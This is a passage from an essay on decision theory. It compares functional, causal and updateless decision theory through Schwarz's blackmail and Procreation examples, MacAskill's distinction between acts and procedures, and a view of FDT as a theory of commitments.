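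A commenter objected that FDT does pay if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and a fraction e of those who would refuse, and that ruin is as bad as losing $100,000. A policy of paying costs $1 and a policy of refusing costs $100,000e on average, so FDT refuses only if e is below 1 in 100,000. Schwarz accepts that FDT sometimes pays, but his objection holds if there is even one case in which FDT refuses, and FDT does refuse when the blackmailer is reliable enough.

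Schwarz distinguishes two ways agents can fare better. Among people who face the same choice, such as whether to pay a blackmailer or whether to take both boxes when the million is visible, CDT agents do better. FDT agents may do better over a lifetime because they get better choices. He thinks it is fairer to compare the theories across many decision problems, however those problems came about, but admits that he can't prove this to someone who prefers the lifetime average.

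Schwarz also thinks that an engineer could get many of FDT's benefits by changing what a CDT agent wants. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay blackmailers, so they will leave it alone. It would still take both boxes in the transparent problem, but Schwarz says that problem practically never arises in a world like ours. One commenter complained that this proposal erases the distinction between goals and strategies, which leaves no standard for comparing decision theories. Such a comparison does need agents with the same utilities. A proud agent that refuses to pay wants something different from a humble one that pays, so its refusal doesn't make it a better decision-maker.

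In Procreation, Schwarz's oddest example, having a child would make your life miserable, but you have reason to believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. Schwarz argues that FDT therefore recommends having a child, and that FDT agents in this problem have much worse lives than CDT agents.

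A commenter replied that the comparison is unfair because the CDT agent can choose a good life, while the FDT agent's alternative to misery is not existing. The commenter was defending FDT with the two-boxers' complaint about unequal opportunities.

The ranking also depends on whether the average includes people who never existed. Suppose a good life is worth 100, a miserable one 20 and not existing 0, and every father follows the same theory as his child would. Suppose also that 10 percent of fathers have a child even if the theory recommends against it.

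| Average over | FDT | CDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children who exist | 20 | 100 |
| All possible children | 20 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

Counting only living people leaves out those who are not alive because of the theory they followed, just as counting only people who see a full Box B leaves out those who see an empty one because of their theory.

### Acts and commitments

Some of these disagreements might disappear if the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill suggests that CDT and EDT say which acts are right, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue about which procedure an agent should follow. A chess player wins by checkmate, but "try to checkmate the king" is poor advice for the opening. Similarly, an agent that always tries to choose the right act may do worse than one that follows some other rule.

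MacAskill doubts that FDT wins if the theories are scored as decision procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill answers that it depends on the world she lives in. If he knew what was in the boxes and she didn't, he would want her to follow CDT, and if people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. He also thinks that the best procedure for a real person would be a set of rough rules, because nobody can constantly calculate expected utilities.

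His alternative is to use CDT to evaluate everything separately, including acts, characters and rules, so that the right sort of person may sometimes perform the wrong act. A defender of FDT objected that the theories aren't in the same position, because agents using CDT or EDT would often switch to FDT if they could choose a procedure for later problems, while agents using FDT would keep it. Demski's objection that one agent's decisions shouldn't work against each other also applies to this kind of separate evaluation.

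MacAskill's version also doesn't reproduce all of UDT's recommendations. Suppose you first hear of counterfactual mugging when the coin has already landed heads and the predictor is asking for $100. If you will never play again, neither paying nor being the sort of person who pays can now cause any benefit. Both are therefore mistakes according to CDT, but UDT still recommends paying.

Another proposal treats FDT as a theory of commitments instead of a rival theory of acts. You would commit, once and as early as possible, to doing whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do. When you later see a full Box B, you can agree with CDT that taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more, and still leave Box A to keep your commitment. You don't have to believe that your choice affects the prediction or that one-boxing is the better act.

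This makes one-boxing easier to understand, but many of the hard cases involve people who made no commitment, or made one only after the prediction. The theory can specify what they should have done earlier, but CDT and FDT still give different answers about what they should do now. People who committed in time face a similar question when they find the bomb in Left. Unless the commitment makes it impossible for them to take Right, they still have to decide whether to keep a commitment that will kill them.
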